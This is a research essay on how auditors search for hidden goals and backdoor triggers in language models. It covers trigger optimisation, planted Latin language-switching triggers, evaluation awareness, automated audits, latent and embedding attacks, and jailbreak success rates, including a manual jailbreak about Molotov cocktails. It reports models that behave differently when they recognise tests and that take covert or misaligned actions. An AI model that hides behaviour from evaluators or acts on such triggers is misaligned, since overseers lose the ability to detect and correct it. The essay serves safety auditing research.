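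Li, Han and colleagues also use imperfect strings to repair models. Their program looks for three tokens that make the model respond to harmful questions much as it does to harmless ones, then weakens the neurons that these tokens affect most. Across six models, this reduced the success rate of the planted attacks by more than 95% in relative terms, while changing about 0.1% of the neurons and preserving 97% of normal performance on average. A string doesn't have to match the planted trigger for this repair to work, as long as it activates the same neurons. However, a string that doesn't match the trigger can't help predict which users would have encountered it.

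### Whether triggers use the model's ordinary machinery

The auditor searches with a feature that researchers identified on ordinary text, so her search can lead her to a trigger only if the trigger acts through that feature. Two studies from the same French research group examined whether triggers act through such features in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

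In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ran a model with a real trigger, saved the average output of one head, and inserted it into a run with a fake Latin trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used a similar method to find the heads that carry information about natural French or German, comparing contexts in that language with English ones.

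They then compared the ten most important heads in each group. Across three model sizes, the two groups shared three to six of these heads, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language machinery. Disabling the shared heads disrupted German output, but it had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, which fits this conclusion less well. The reason may be that these models were trained on so much French that it became a default.

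Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter model. Early layers combined the nine trigger tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. In the middle layers, probes that reliably recognized natural French classified the triggered text as English. But corrupting the activation at that position in any layer prevented the switch to French, so the signal must have been present there. The last layer then turned the signal into French output, using the same component as for natural French.

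The studies disagree mainly about the middle layers, and their results may be compatible. The most clearly shared heads for French in this model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues also found that natural French has no stable direction in many of the middle layers, so it is uncertain whether the trigger's signal is at right angles to that of natural French. It is more certain that a standard language probe does not detect the trigger's signal.

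If a hidden goal worked the same way, the search would depend heavily on which layer the auditor's feature came from. A search on a "deception" feature in the middle of the network could find texts that involve ordinary deception and never move toward the trigger. A target near the output might work better. But neither study supports a firm conclusion about harmful behaviour. Switching between languages is a simple, well-defined effect, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also use mechanisms the model already has.

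The Latin trigger also shows why partial credit varies. Reordering its three words left the success rate above 96%, except when they were completely reversed, which lowered it to 70%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across the words, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. A search could therefore succeed with several word orders, but it would still need to assemble whole words from tokens that may mean nothing on their own.

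### Triggers in memorized training data

Another approach starts without optimization. Models memorize some of their training data, so a model whose trigger was planted with a few hundred examples may repeat parts of them. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes, has a model generate text, looks for recurring pieces, and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and attention. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

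A trigger found in this way can be the text that the model saw in training, which the searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge failed to find. But the method works best for triggers that are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's starting point on a model whose trigger is a way of writing that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the planted behaviour. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it was too calm to activate the trigger.

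The experiment didn't use the complete scanner, and more samples would probably have included more relevant texts. Still, an auditor would have had to notice that one question among 511 irrelevant texts. The paper's scoring method ranked it second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. After noticing it, she could have tried variations on Harry Potter and perhaps found the trigger.

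### How far planted triggers resemble unplanned goals

The tests above are an imperfect guide to the unplanted goals that worry auditors, and some of the tests' difficulties come from the planting. A search for a three-token password gets no guidance from a partly correct guess, because the designer chose an arbitrary phrase. An unplanted goal would more likely depend on circumstances that affect its chances of success, such as weak supervision or access to money. Many texts describe these circumstances to different degrees, so a search might receive more guidance.

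Deliberate concealment is also less likely in ordinary training, because no designer is trying to hide a trigger. Straznickas and colleagues warn that a skilled adversary might be able to hide one so that finding it amounts to breaking a code, although researchers have demonstrated this only for simple models. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that developers could still produce a milder form of concealment by accident, if they train a model with an unplanned goal on the failures they happen to find.

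The auditor's task is harder in other respects. Competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew the exact text of every payload, had 200 of the triggers as examples, and could compare the model with its original version. An auditor may have an earlier version of her model, but she has no list of outputs and no examples of the trigger. A hidden goal may not have a characteristic output. It could lead to a misleading summary in one conversation and an undisclosed change to a file in another, so a search would have no single text whose probability it could maximize. Scanning for memorized examples won't help if the model didn't learn the goal from a special set of examples.

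The tests with audits and news dates are therefore better guides than those with passwords, because their triggers are situations that a model has to recognize. The problem of unintended triggers probably also carries over, because many strings can produce a given output regardless of who caused the model to produce it.

An auditor can also use planted triggers to measure how often her search succeeds. She could train copies of her model to lie, each about a different kind of log entry, and have a colleague who doesn't know the triggers run the search on them. Suppose the search finds 8 of 20 triggers, a miss rate of 60%, and she initially puts the chance that the real model has a similar hidden goal at 10%. If the search then finds nothing in the real model, her estimate should fall to (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9), or about 6%. If the search had found only one of the 20 planted triggers,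 her estimate would fall only to 9.5%. Both calculations assume that an unplanned trigger is about as hard to find as the planted ones, which no experiment has yet measured.

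## Whether fluent text comes closer to real triggers

The triggers that researchers plant are often ordinary English, such as "lovely blooming flower" or a news headline, but searches for them mostly return text that nobody would write. An obvious remedy is to make the search produce fluent text. In favour of this, Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, more revealing of the model's mechanisms, and more general, because they represent patterns that trigger similar behaviour.

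The auditor could follow this advice by giving fluency more weight in her search. Her twenty tokens would then look more like a sentence, but the feature's reading would probably fall below 40, so she needs to know what she would gain from the added fluency.

### Letting language models rewrite the strings

EPO changes one token at a time, but turning nonsense into a sentence usually takes several changes at once. The two variants by Graham and colleagues use other language models to change several tokens together.

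In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current strings every 50 rounds, ranked by activation. It is instructed to write grammatical paraphrases of the best strings, along with other strings that test different guesses about what the feature responds to. EPO then continues from the new strings. In EPO-Inpainting, the program calculates how much each token contributes to the activation and keeps the top quarter, plus a random selection of the rest. Every 15 rounds, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text replaces the tokens that were not kept.

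The table shows results for the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B and includes only strings with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9. An activation of 1 equals that of the strongest example from a text corpus.

| Method | Average activation | Latents on which it beat EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 3% |

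The variants' lead over EPO is modest, and for EPO-Assist it could be chance. They improved most on latents that respond to a wide vocabulary, as a "deception" feature probably does. GPT-4o on its own had each latent's published description and strongest corpus examples, but it couldn't measure activations. Its fluent text activated the latents weakly.

GPT-4o did much better on the benchmark's story task, in which a program rewrites one sentence of a story to make a target word a more likely continuation than the original word. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 stories with five target words each, though their main results use one word per story. GPT-4o, which knew the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories and human writers on 98.5%. A language model can write the text itself when it is easy to guess what kind will work. Access to the internals of the model being tested helps more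 when nobody can guess, for example when the model has a goal the auditor hasn't thought of.

### What a fluency limit lets through

To check whether cross-entropy reflects fluency, Graham and colleagues had five people rate 80 rewritten sentences. Lower cross-entropy correlated with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.94, though text with a cross-entropy below 3 often repeats the same words.

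The upper limit is high, however. A cross-entropy of 9 means the language model gives a typical token a probability of about one in 8,000. By Thompson and colleagues' figures for short passages from the Pile, 9 would be almost five standard deviations above the average, although they used a different model.

Optimization also makes perplexity a less reliable measure of fluency. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that their optimized strings read somewhat worse than ordinary text of the same perplexity. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses some of its value once people optimize for it. One of their strings begins "ikr afterlife", continues with fragments of code and ends up mentioning James Bond films. Its perplexity is about 180, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of 5.2, well inside the permitted range. The correlation of 0.94 comes from comparing texts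 whose cross-entropy differs widely, so it doesn't show that optimized and natural texts with the same cross-entropy read equally well. Straznickas and colleagues suggest that measuring perplexity with a larger model, or with several models, may reduce the problem.

Even fluent text can exploit the score. The sentence about shingles that made "rash" more likely in the healthcare story was nonsense, but a fluent sentence such as "He had spent the spring at home with shingles and a fever" would probably work the same way. In another story, the program added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the likely continuation changed from "secure" to "vulnerable".

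Graham and colleagues inspected results for 20 stories to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO and GCG each inserted the target word in eight of them, and EPO-Assist did so in two. Second meanings and added conjunctions were rare. Fluent text saves the auditor time because these shortcuts are quick to spot in it, but requiring fluency doesn't prevent them.

The limit also partly explains why EPO beat GCG in the tests by Graham and colleagues but lost to it in those by Cardoso and colleagues, who ignored fluency. On the Gemma latents, 59% of GCG's strings fell outside the permitted range, compared with 10% of EPO's. GCG had no string within that range for 22 of the 102 latents.

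The fluency limit can't explain the whole difference. Without it, EPO's strings still had a higher average activation than GCG's, 3.33 against 2.18, though EPO improved eight strings per run in that comparison and GCG only one. The choice of score also mattered. When Graham and colleagues used the average activation over the whole string instead of its peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency limit.

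The choice of helper for EPO-Assist led to a similar reversal. With GPT-4o-mini as the helper instead of the larger GPT-4o, the story sentences were more fluent but shifted the model's predictions less on average. More of them fell within the permitted range, so the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the comparisons within that range.

### Whether fluent strings are easier to interpret

Cardoso and colleagues tested two ways a fluency penalty might help an auditor understand a feature. The penalty could keep the search from getting stuck among nonsense strings that activate the feature only weakly, and it could exclude strings that activate the feature strongly but show no pattern a person can recognize.

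The first test added EPO's penalty to GCG at weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 and used 50 mostly difficult latents. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty made the search worse.

Three raters, including one of the researchers, judged strings for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, the corpus examples that activated it most strongly, and three strings in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. They rated each string from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern matching the examples). The penalty did not significantly change the ratings. Among the plain GCG strings, activation and rating had a correlation of 0.645. The vast majority of the plain GCG strings that activated a latent more strongly than any corpus example were interpretable, even though they were not optimized for fluency.

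This suggests that very high readings often come from a concentrated form of the feature's real pattern rather than from interference. But the raters knew what each latent responds to, whereas the auditor has only a label she has reason to doubt. It is also easier to recognize magnets in a jumble of tokens than to recognize deception. The researchers also added ten of the 60 latents because their strings exceeded the corpus maximum, which may have strengthened the correlation.

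Cardoso and colleagues also argue that fluency matters less when searching for text that activates a feature than when searching for text that produces a behaviour. A jailbreak can succeed through several mechanisms, so a search for harmful output may find one that nobody was looking for, whereas a search on a feature specifies its target inside the model. This is a good argument for leaving out the fluency penalty when the auditor wants to know what her feature responds to, but it doesn't help her predict what the model will do with realistic text.

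In Melamed and colleagues' experiments on evil twins, adding a fluency penalty also made the optimized prompts reproduce the original prompt's effect less faithfully, though they contained fewer strange tokens. Across 100 prompts, the version without the penalty came closer to the original 70% of the time. The version with the penalty still beat GPT-4's readable guesses on 81%.

A milder constraint excluded the roughly 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens that did not appear in an English corpus. The resulting prompts had fewer special characters, and their match with the originals did not change significantly. An auditor could therefore remove some of the strangeness in optimized text without weakening the result.

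The gains from EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting do not necessarily conflict with these findings, because the methods use fluency differently. A fluency penalty rejects changes that would raise the activation, including intermediate steps toward a better string. The two variants keep EPO's penalty but add candidates written by a language model, which can change many tokens at once. ADAPT, which received the highest ratings from the three raters, also takes many of its candidates from a model's predictions and applies its penalty mainly in later rounds. No experiment has isolated this difference, but the results suggest that a language model is more useful for proposing candidates than for penalizing them.

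### The probability of a string and of a situation

Fluent strings are by definition more likely than gibberish, since cross-entropy measures how probable a text is. A 20-token string with a mean cross-entropy of 3 nats per token (the unit for natural logarithms) has a total of 60 nats, so the language model gives it a probability of e^−60, or about 9 × 10^−27. At 5 nats per token, the probability is e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44.

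The more fluent string is about 2 × 10^17 times more likely, but this makes no practical difference because both strings are so improbable. If a deployed model receives a billion messages, the expected number of exact copies of even the more fluent string is about 9 × 10^−18.

As in Hubinger's formula, the relevant quantity is how often the class of situation occurs. Suppose that 10^23 different strings all describe a user who asks for a summary of a contract, and that each has a probability of 9 × 10^−27. Any one of these strings will almost certainly never appear, but together they make up about 0.09% of messages, or 900,000 in a billion.

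Fluency can therefore be a poor guide to how often a model encounters a kind of text. "The lighthouse keeper asked for an audit of the bakery on the moon" is fluent, but a model will rarely receive such a request. Server logs routinely contain random identifiers of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, even though any particular identifier has a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. A search that strongly favours fluent text may avoid logs, code and tables, which deployed models process constantly. Such a search could miss the auditor's four log tokens, for example.

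Fluent text also doesn't always reveal a more general trigger than gibberish does. Graham and colleagues support the claim about generality with earlier work on computer vision, and their own experiments don't measure it. The planted password "lovely blooming flower" is fluent but works only in that exact wording, while the auditor's gibberish led her to a whole class of log entries. Fluent text does make generality easier to test, because she can paraphrase a sentence fifty times and count how many versions still work. With gibberish, she first has to find which tokens matter and what kind of ordinary text contains them.

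### Text that a model may take for a test

Fluent inputs are harder for simple filters to detect. Straznickas and colleagues describe rejecting high-perplexity inputs as a common defence against attacks, and this defence would block gibberish. Evading filters matters mainly for misuse, since an ordinary user who accidentally triggers a hidden goal isn't trying to get past one.

A more serious possibility for hidden goals is that the model recognizes the input as a test. A model might conceal its goal until it infers that it is in real use. If it treats the auditor's odd string as a sign of testing, it will behave well, and a search based on its behaviour will find nothing. A model may also misbehave in a test because it infers that its actions have no real consequences, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

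Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. They asked 12 models which kind each transcript was, using up to five questions chosen separately for each model. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

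Much of the evaluation material is short questions and answers in ordinary language, so fluency alone doesn't make a test look like real use. The results probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly, though a model could also answer dishonestly. Authorship also complicates the comparison, because every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like deployment than those written by other models. It explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores for deployment transcripts.

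Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they suspect a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used it to separate real conversations from items in an honesty test.

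At the best layer, the AUC exceeded 0.7 for every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show it. The internal evidence is also limited because real conversations differ from test items in topic and style. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations toward the evaluation side of the direction, some models talked more about being tested, so the direction seems somewhat connected to the concept of evaluation.

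It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to elicit them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed results from other models. Adding or removing reasoning about tests changed the rate of covert actions in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models in another.

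Researchers can also deliberately train a model to behave differently when it recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this, then adjusted the model's activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that a model can hide behaviour in this way and that an auditor with access to its internals can sometimes uncover it. It doesn't show how often models learn to hide behaviour without such training.

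None of these experiments used optimized gibberish, so nobody knows whether models usually treat it as a test. A garbled string might resemble a researcher's attack or a damaged file that a user has pasted in. The auditor could check by asking her model about the string, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did with transcripts, or by measuring an evaluation direction while the model reads it. She could also add a penalty for that direction to her search, but this would be risky because the direction comes from ordinary sentences and may not represent the same thing when the model reads gibberish.

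### Scenarios written by language models

Another approach is to have a language model write the inputs from the start. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that lead another model to a chosen behaviour. The investigator model first learns from examples and then from feedback on which prompts work. A further training method pushes it toward strategies it hasn't used yet.

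The resulting prompts were readable. They succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and when the aim was to produce false claims, they did so 85% of the time. A search for fluent prompts can therefore succeed when it targets a known behaviour. But an auditor looking for a hidden goal may not know which behaviour to request, and a successful jailbreak is a benign failure in Christiano's sense.

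Automated audits construct whole situations. In Petri, a widely used tool from Anthropic, an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the users and simulates the results of the target model's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes related auditing agents that look for deception and hidden goals. Researchers used these agents to test Claude Opus 4 before its release.

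The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used a modified version of Petri to simulate an AI research assistant working inside Anthropic. Its scenarios vary the motivation for the research, the research activity, whether the model faces replacement, and how much autonomy it has. Unlike a gradient-optimized string, each scenario comes with a readable description. An auditor can use this description as α in Hubinger's formula and try to estimate how often the situation will arise.

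Petri's auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, for example when the target refuses or mentions that it is being tested. This helps the search but makes the results harder to count. If the target mentions a test in the first attempt but not in the second, it is unclear whether to count the case as evaluation awareness, because the target may be just as suspicious the second time without mentioning it.

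How real these scenarios look depends partly on who judges them. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), human raters gave an average realism score of 4.10 out of 5 to scenarios from Petri, from a similar tool called Bloom, and from human writers. People had already screened the machine-written scenarios for realism. A model that has read many evaluations may detect regularities that human raters miss.

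*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested having Petri's auditor draft each turn several times and revise the drafts after criticism. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, this raised the realism win rate, a comparative measure of how realistic the audits look, from 10% to 26%. The target also made fewer remarks about being tested. The improvement is substantial, but at 26% a model could still often notice that an audit isn't real.

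Some researchers therefore start from real transcripts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins with public coding sessions in which nothing went wrong and lets an auditor continue them. It also describes LURE, a related method that replays real sessions and adds a single request to test the model's alignment. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5 began with selected sessions of its staff using Claude Code, a programming tool.

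Real transcript beginnings avoid some of the contradictions of invented ones, but they can contain traces of the model that wrote them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models replace up to nine messages at the end of deployment transcripts. The original model's family still affected how much a transcript looked like a test, so they recommend using transcripts from the same family as the model being examined.

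Scenarios written by language models have other gaps. Petri tests hypotheses that a researcher specifies, so it may miss a goal that nobody has suspected. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditors, when asked to play malicious users, often refuse or fail to obtain harmful results, which makes the target look safer than it is. Straznickas and colleagues add that language models write a narrower range of prompts than gradient-based searches can reach. They expect combining the two methods to produce stronger attacks.

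In the 2026 episodes described earlier, which Anthropic disclosed, the unwanted behaviour began with obstacles or opportunities in ordinary work, such as a missing tool for deleting files or a database search that happened to return the answer. In its accounts, Anthropic doesn't attribute the behaviour to unusual wording.

Such situations are easier to write as scenarios than to find by swapping tokens, because they develop over many steps and depend on what the model has already done. The auditor could use her search to find one element of a scenario and have a language model write the rest. She would take real sessions in which an agent reads server logs, insert entries with and without her four tokens, and have the audited model continue. If it gives false reports more often after entries with the tokens, she has found a realistic input that produces the behaviour, even though the tokens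 came from unnatural text. If the reports stay accurate, she should also check whether the model detected that the sessions were tests before she dismisses the tokens as a clue.

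## Whether attacks on embeddings and activations come closer

Every search so far has to produce the trigger as text, and for some triggers no program can do this. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Suppose a model multiplies any two large numbers in its input and misbehaves if the result is RSA-2048. A researcher could understand this mechanism perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers it. If somebody publishes the factors years later, the model will misbehave when its input includes a news article that contains them.

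The model's activations must, however, indicate when the check has succeeded. In the simplest case, a single activation is 0 when the product is wrong and 1 when it is right. The researcher can't supply the factors, but she can set that activation to 1 while the model reads an ordinary sentence and see what the later layers do.

Christiano called such a stand-in for an input a pseudo-input, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets two conditions for it. If some real input would make the model misbehave, the searcher must be able to find a pseudo-input that would too. And a model without a hidden goal must be able to behave well on every pseudo-input the searcher is allowed to choose, because otherwise every model would fail the search.

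### Forcing a state without knowing its cause

A 2022 proposal called latent adversarial training turned this idea into a procedure. While a model processes an ordinary input, an adversary changes some of its activations to make it behave badly. The developers then train the model to behave well despite the change. The proposal's premise was that early in training, a deceptive model might have a part that detects whether it is being trained, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. The adversary could flip that switch without knowing which inputs would normally flip it.

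An adversary with no limits could always make the model fail. If the model must never write the word "kill", for example, the adversary can push the last layer's activations toward that word until the model writes it. The proposal therefore barred the adversary from the last few layers, limited the size of each change, and suggested letting it alter only a fraction of a layer's activations, such as 10%. It also warned that the training has to begin early, because it could not make a robustly deceptive model safe.

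One objection is that finding the right inner state is no easier than finding the right input. Its strength depends on how the model represents the condition. If one activation controls the bad behaviour and has a smooth effect on the output, the gradient leads the search straight to it. But a model could also spread the condition over hundreds of activations that have no effect unless all of them have the right values, and the search would then have as little guidance as a search for a long password. Training could even favour such an arrangement, since a model whose bad behaviour the adversary can't find scores as well as a model that has none. Ordinary training could produce this arrangement without any intention by the model, although a model that hid its goal on purpose would need to know and control its own activations.

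The adversary can also raise false alarms. A harmless model that is good at predicting a dishonest opponent has to represent dishonest plans, and a small change might turn a prediction into an action. In other cases the trigger may never occur. A model might pursue an unintended goal only when given a text whose SHA-512 hash, a digital fingerprint, consists entirely of zeros. Such a text probably exists, but nobody has proved that it does or has any prospect of finding one. An attack on the activations could reveal this goal, even though the chance that the condition comes true in deployment, the first factor in Hubinger's formula, would be practically zero.

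### What the attacks compute

An embedding attack adds a list of numbers δ, called a perturbation, to the embeddings of an input x. In the usual version it looks for

max over δ of L(F(e(x) + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here e(x) stands for the embeddings, F for the rest of the model and y for the answer the developers want. The loss L is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The norm ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the maximum allowed.

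A latent attack does the same at a later layer k:

max over δ of L(G_k(h_k(x) + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where h_k(x) is the activation at layer k and G_k is the part of the model after it. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which accept any departure from the wanted answer, including babble. A targeted attack instead minimizes the loss on a particular unwanted answer, such as instructions for a crime.

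*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses targeted latent attacks, which add a perturbation δ to the model's activations. Each step changes δ in the direction that lowers the loss on the unwanted answer. If δ becomes longer than a limit ε, the program shrinks it back to that length. With ε = 2, for instance, a perturbation of (3, 4) has a length of 5, so it becomes (1.2, 1.6). The program usually attacks four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, and changes only the activations at the prompt's positions.

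These attacks avoid the main difficulty of token search, the unreliable gradient that forces GCG to test so many candidates. An embedding attack can take steps small enough for the gradient to be reliable, and it can adjust every number at every position at once. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, allowed steps as small as 0.000002 in Gemma 2 9B, where 99% of sampled token pairs have embeddings more than 0.025 apart. Their attack could take over 12,000 steps between two unusually close tokens. It can also move partway toward both halves of a two-token word in the same step.

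### What a small perturbation means

At the embedding layer, a small ε nearly guarantees that the perturbed state is unrealistic. Replacing a token moves its embedding at least as far as the nearest other token's embedding. If ε is smaller than that distance, the original is the only text with the same number of tokens within the limit, and every other point the attack can reach corresponds to no text.

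At later layers, the activation at one position depends on all the text before it, so different texts can produce activations that are much closer together. But limiting the norm of a perturbation restricts only its size, and its direction matters too. Suppose that on ordinary text, activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A perturbation of length 1 would be unremarkable along the first direction but ten standard deviations along the second. In an experiment on removing knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues tried rescaling the activations so that natural variation was equal in all directions, then limiting the perturbation in the rescaled space. This rules out some strange states, but values that are each normal can still form a combination that no text produces.

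A limit can also exclude the real trigger. Adding a password or a page of server logs to a prompt may change the activations by more than a small ε allows. Easley and Farquhar criticize the assumption that all relevant states lie within some fixed distance of the original. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several values, which finds an ε that works well in training but doesn't show that text can reach the resulting states.

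The auditor could better judge a perturbation's size by measuring distances between real activations. If log entries from different companies typically differ by 30 units at layer 16, a perturbation of length 5 is smaller than the typical difference, but she would still have to check its direction.

### How much one vector can dictate

The strongest reason to doubt these attacks is how much control continuous vectors give over a model's output. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) chose random sequences of tokens and optimized a perturbation to the embedding of a single input token until the model wrote the whole sequence. At a 50% success rate, perturbing one embedding in Pythia-1.4B controlled about 119 output tokens in one set of experiments and about 128 in another. The figure was about 24 tokens for the smallest Pythia model Fort tested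 and about 105 for the largest, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

Token search was far weaker than the embedding attack. In Pythia-70M, an attacker who could only replace tokens had to control at least eight of them to determine one output token, while an attacker who could change embeddings had to control only about a twenty-fourth of one token's vector. Fort explains the difference by counting bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, and an embedding of 512 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 8,192. Per bit of input, the two attacks controlled the same amount of output to within about a factor of two. Embedding attacks are therefore powerful mainly because the attacker has more numbers to choose, and most of the extra choices correspond to no text.

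In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector in front of a passage. They optimized the vector, leaving the model unchanged, until the model could reproduce the passage with at least 99% of tokens correct. The table shows the longest passages for which this worked.

| Model | Passages from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
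| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

The figures for random words are more informative because the model can't guess much of such a text by itself. For Pythia-1.4B, the result is close to Fort's, even though the measures differ. Kuratov and colleagues got similar results with fan fiction published after the models' release, so the models didn't need to have seen the passages before.

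If one vector can make a model recite 792 tokens of random words, it can surely make the model recite a confession or a plan to deceive its developers. Such an output is little evidence of what the model would do without the vector. But neither Fort nor Kuratov and colleagues tightly limited the vector's length, and both required exact texts. A search that keeps δ short and targets only some kind of bad behaviour has less freedom to encode the answer in δ, though neither paper shows how much less.

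Fort's experiments suggest another way to reduce that freedom. When one perturbation had to work in n different contexts, each with its own target text, the number of tokens it could determine in each fell in proportion to 1/n. A vector that could determine 128 tokens in one context would determine only about 16 in each of eight. An auditor can therefore require a single perturbation to cause the same kind of misbehaviour across many ordinary prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that such universal attacks would be easier to interpret and more likely to act on the model's main mechanisms.

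Some deployed systems accept continuous inputs. Fort points out that models that accept images insert vectors computed from the image among the text embeddings, and some systems do the same with retrieved documents. In these systems, real inputs can produce more states than text alone can. An attacker who controls the retrieval system may be able to insert a chosen vector directly. But this would be misuse, and an ordinary photograph is no more likely than an ordinary sentence to produce an optimized vector by accident.

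### Training against latent attacks

Training on these artificial states defends well against jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests and compared this with refusal training under embedding and latent attacks. The table shows how often several kinds of jailbreak succeeded afterwards.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
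|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The true rates may be lower, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. As a side effect, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

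The researchers used Llama 2 7B to compare the method with R2D2, which trains a model on gibberish generated by GCG. Training with embedding and latent attacks did at least as well on all but one measure. It needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model, though computing time fell only about 36-fold. Training a model on internal states that text may never produce can therefore still help it resist text attacks.

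Llama 3 could still be defeated in plain language after Sheshadri and colleagues trained it against latent attacks. When they tested the model by hand, they got past this training with a message about a school history course that asked where Molotov cocktails came from and how one is made.

### Removing planted triggers

A more direct test for hidden goals is whether the training removes behaviour whose trigger the developers don't know. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests when a keyword appeared. Their baseline was preference training, in which a model learns to favour the harmless answer in each pair. In the latent version, the adversary perturbed the model's activations at four layers to make it prefer the harmful answer, and the model had to learn to prefer the harmless one anyway.

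A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the triggers.

| Trigger | Untreated, with trigger | Preference training, with trigger | Latent attacks added, with trigger | Latent attacks added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
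| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

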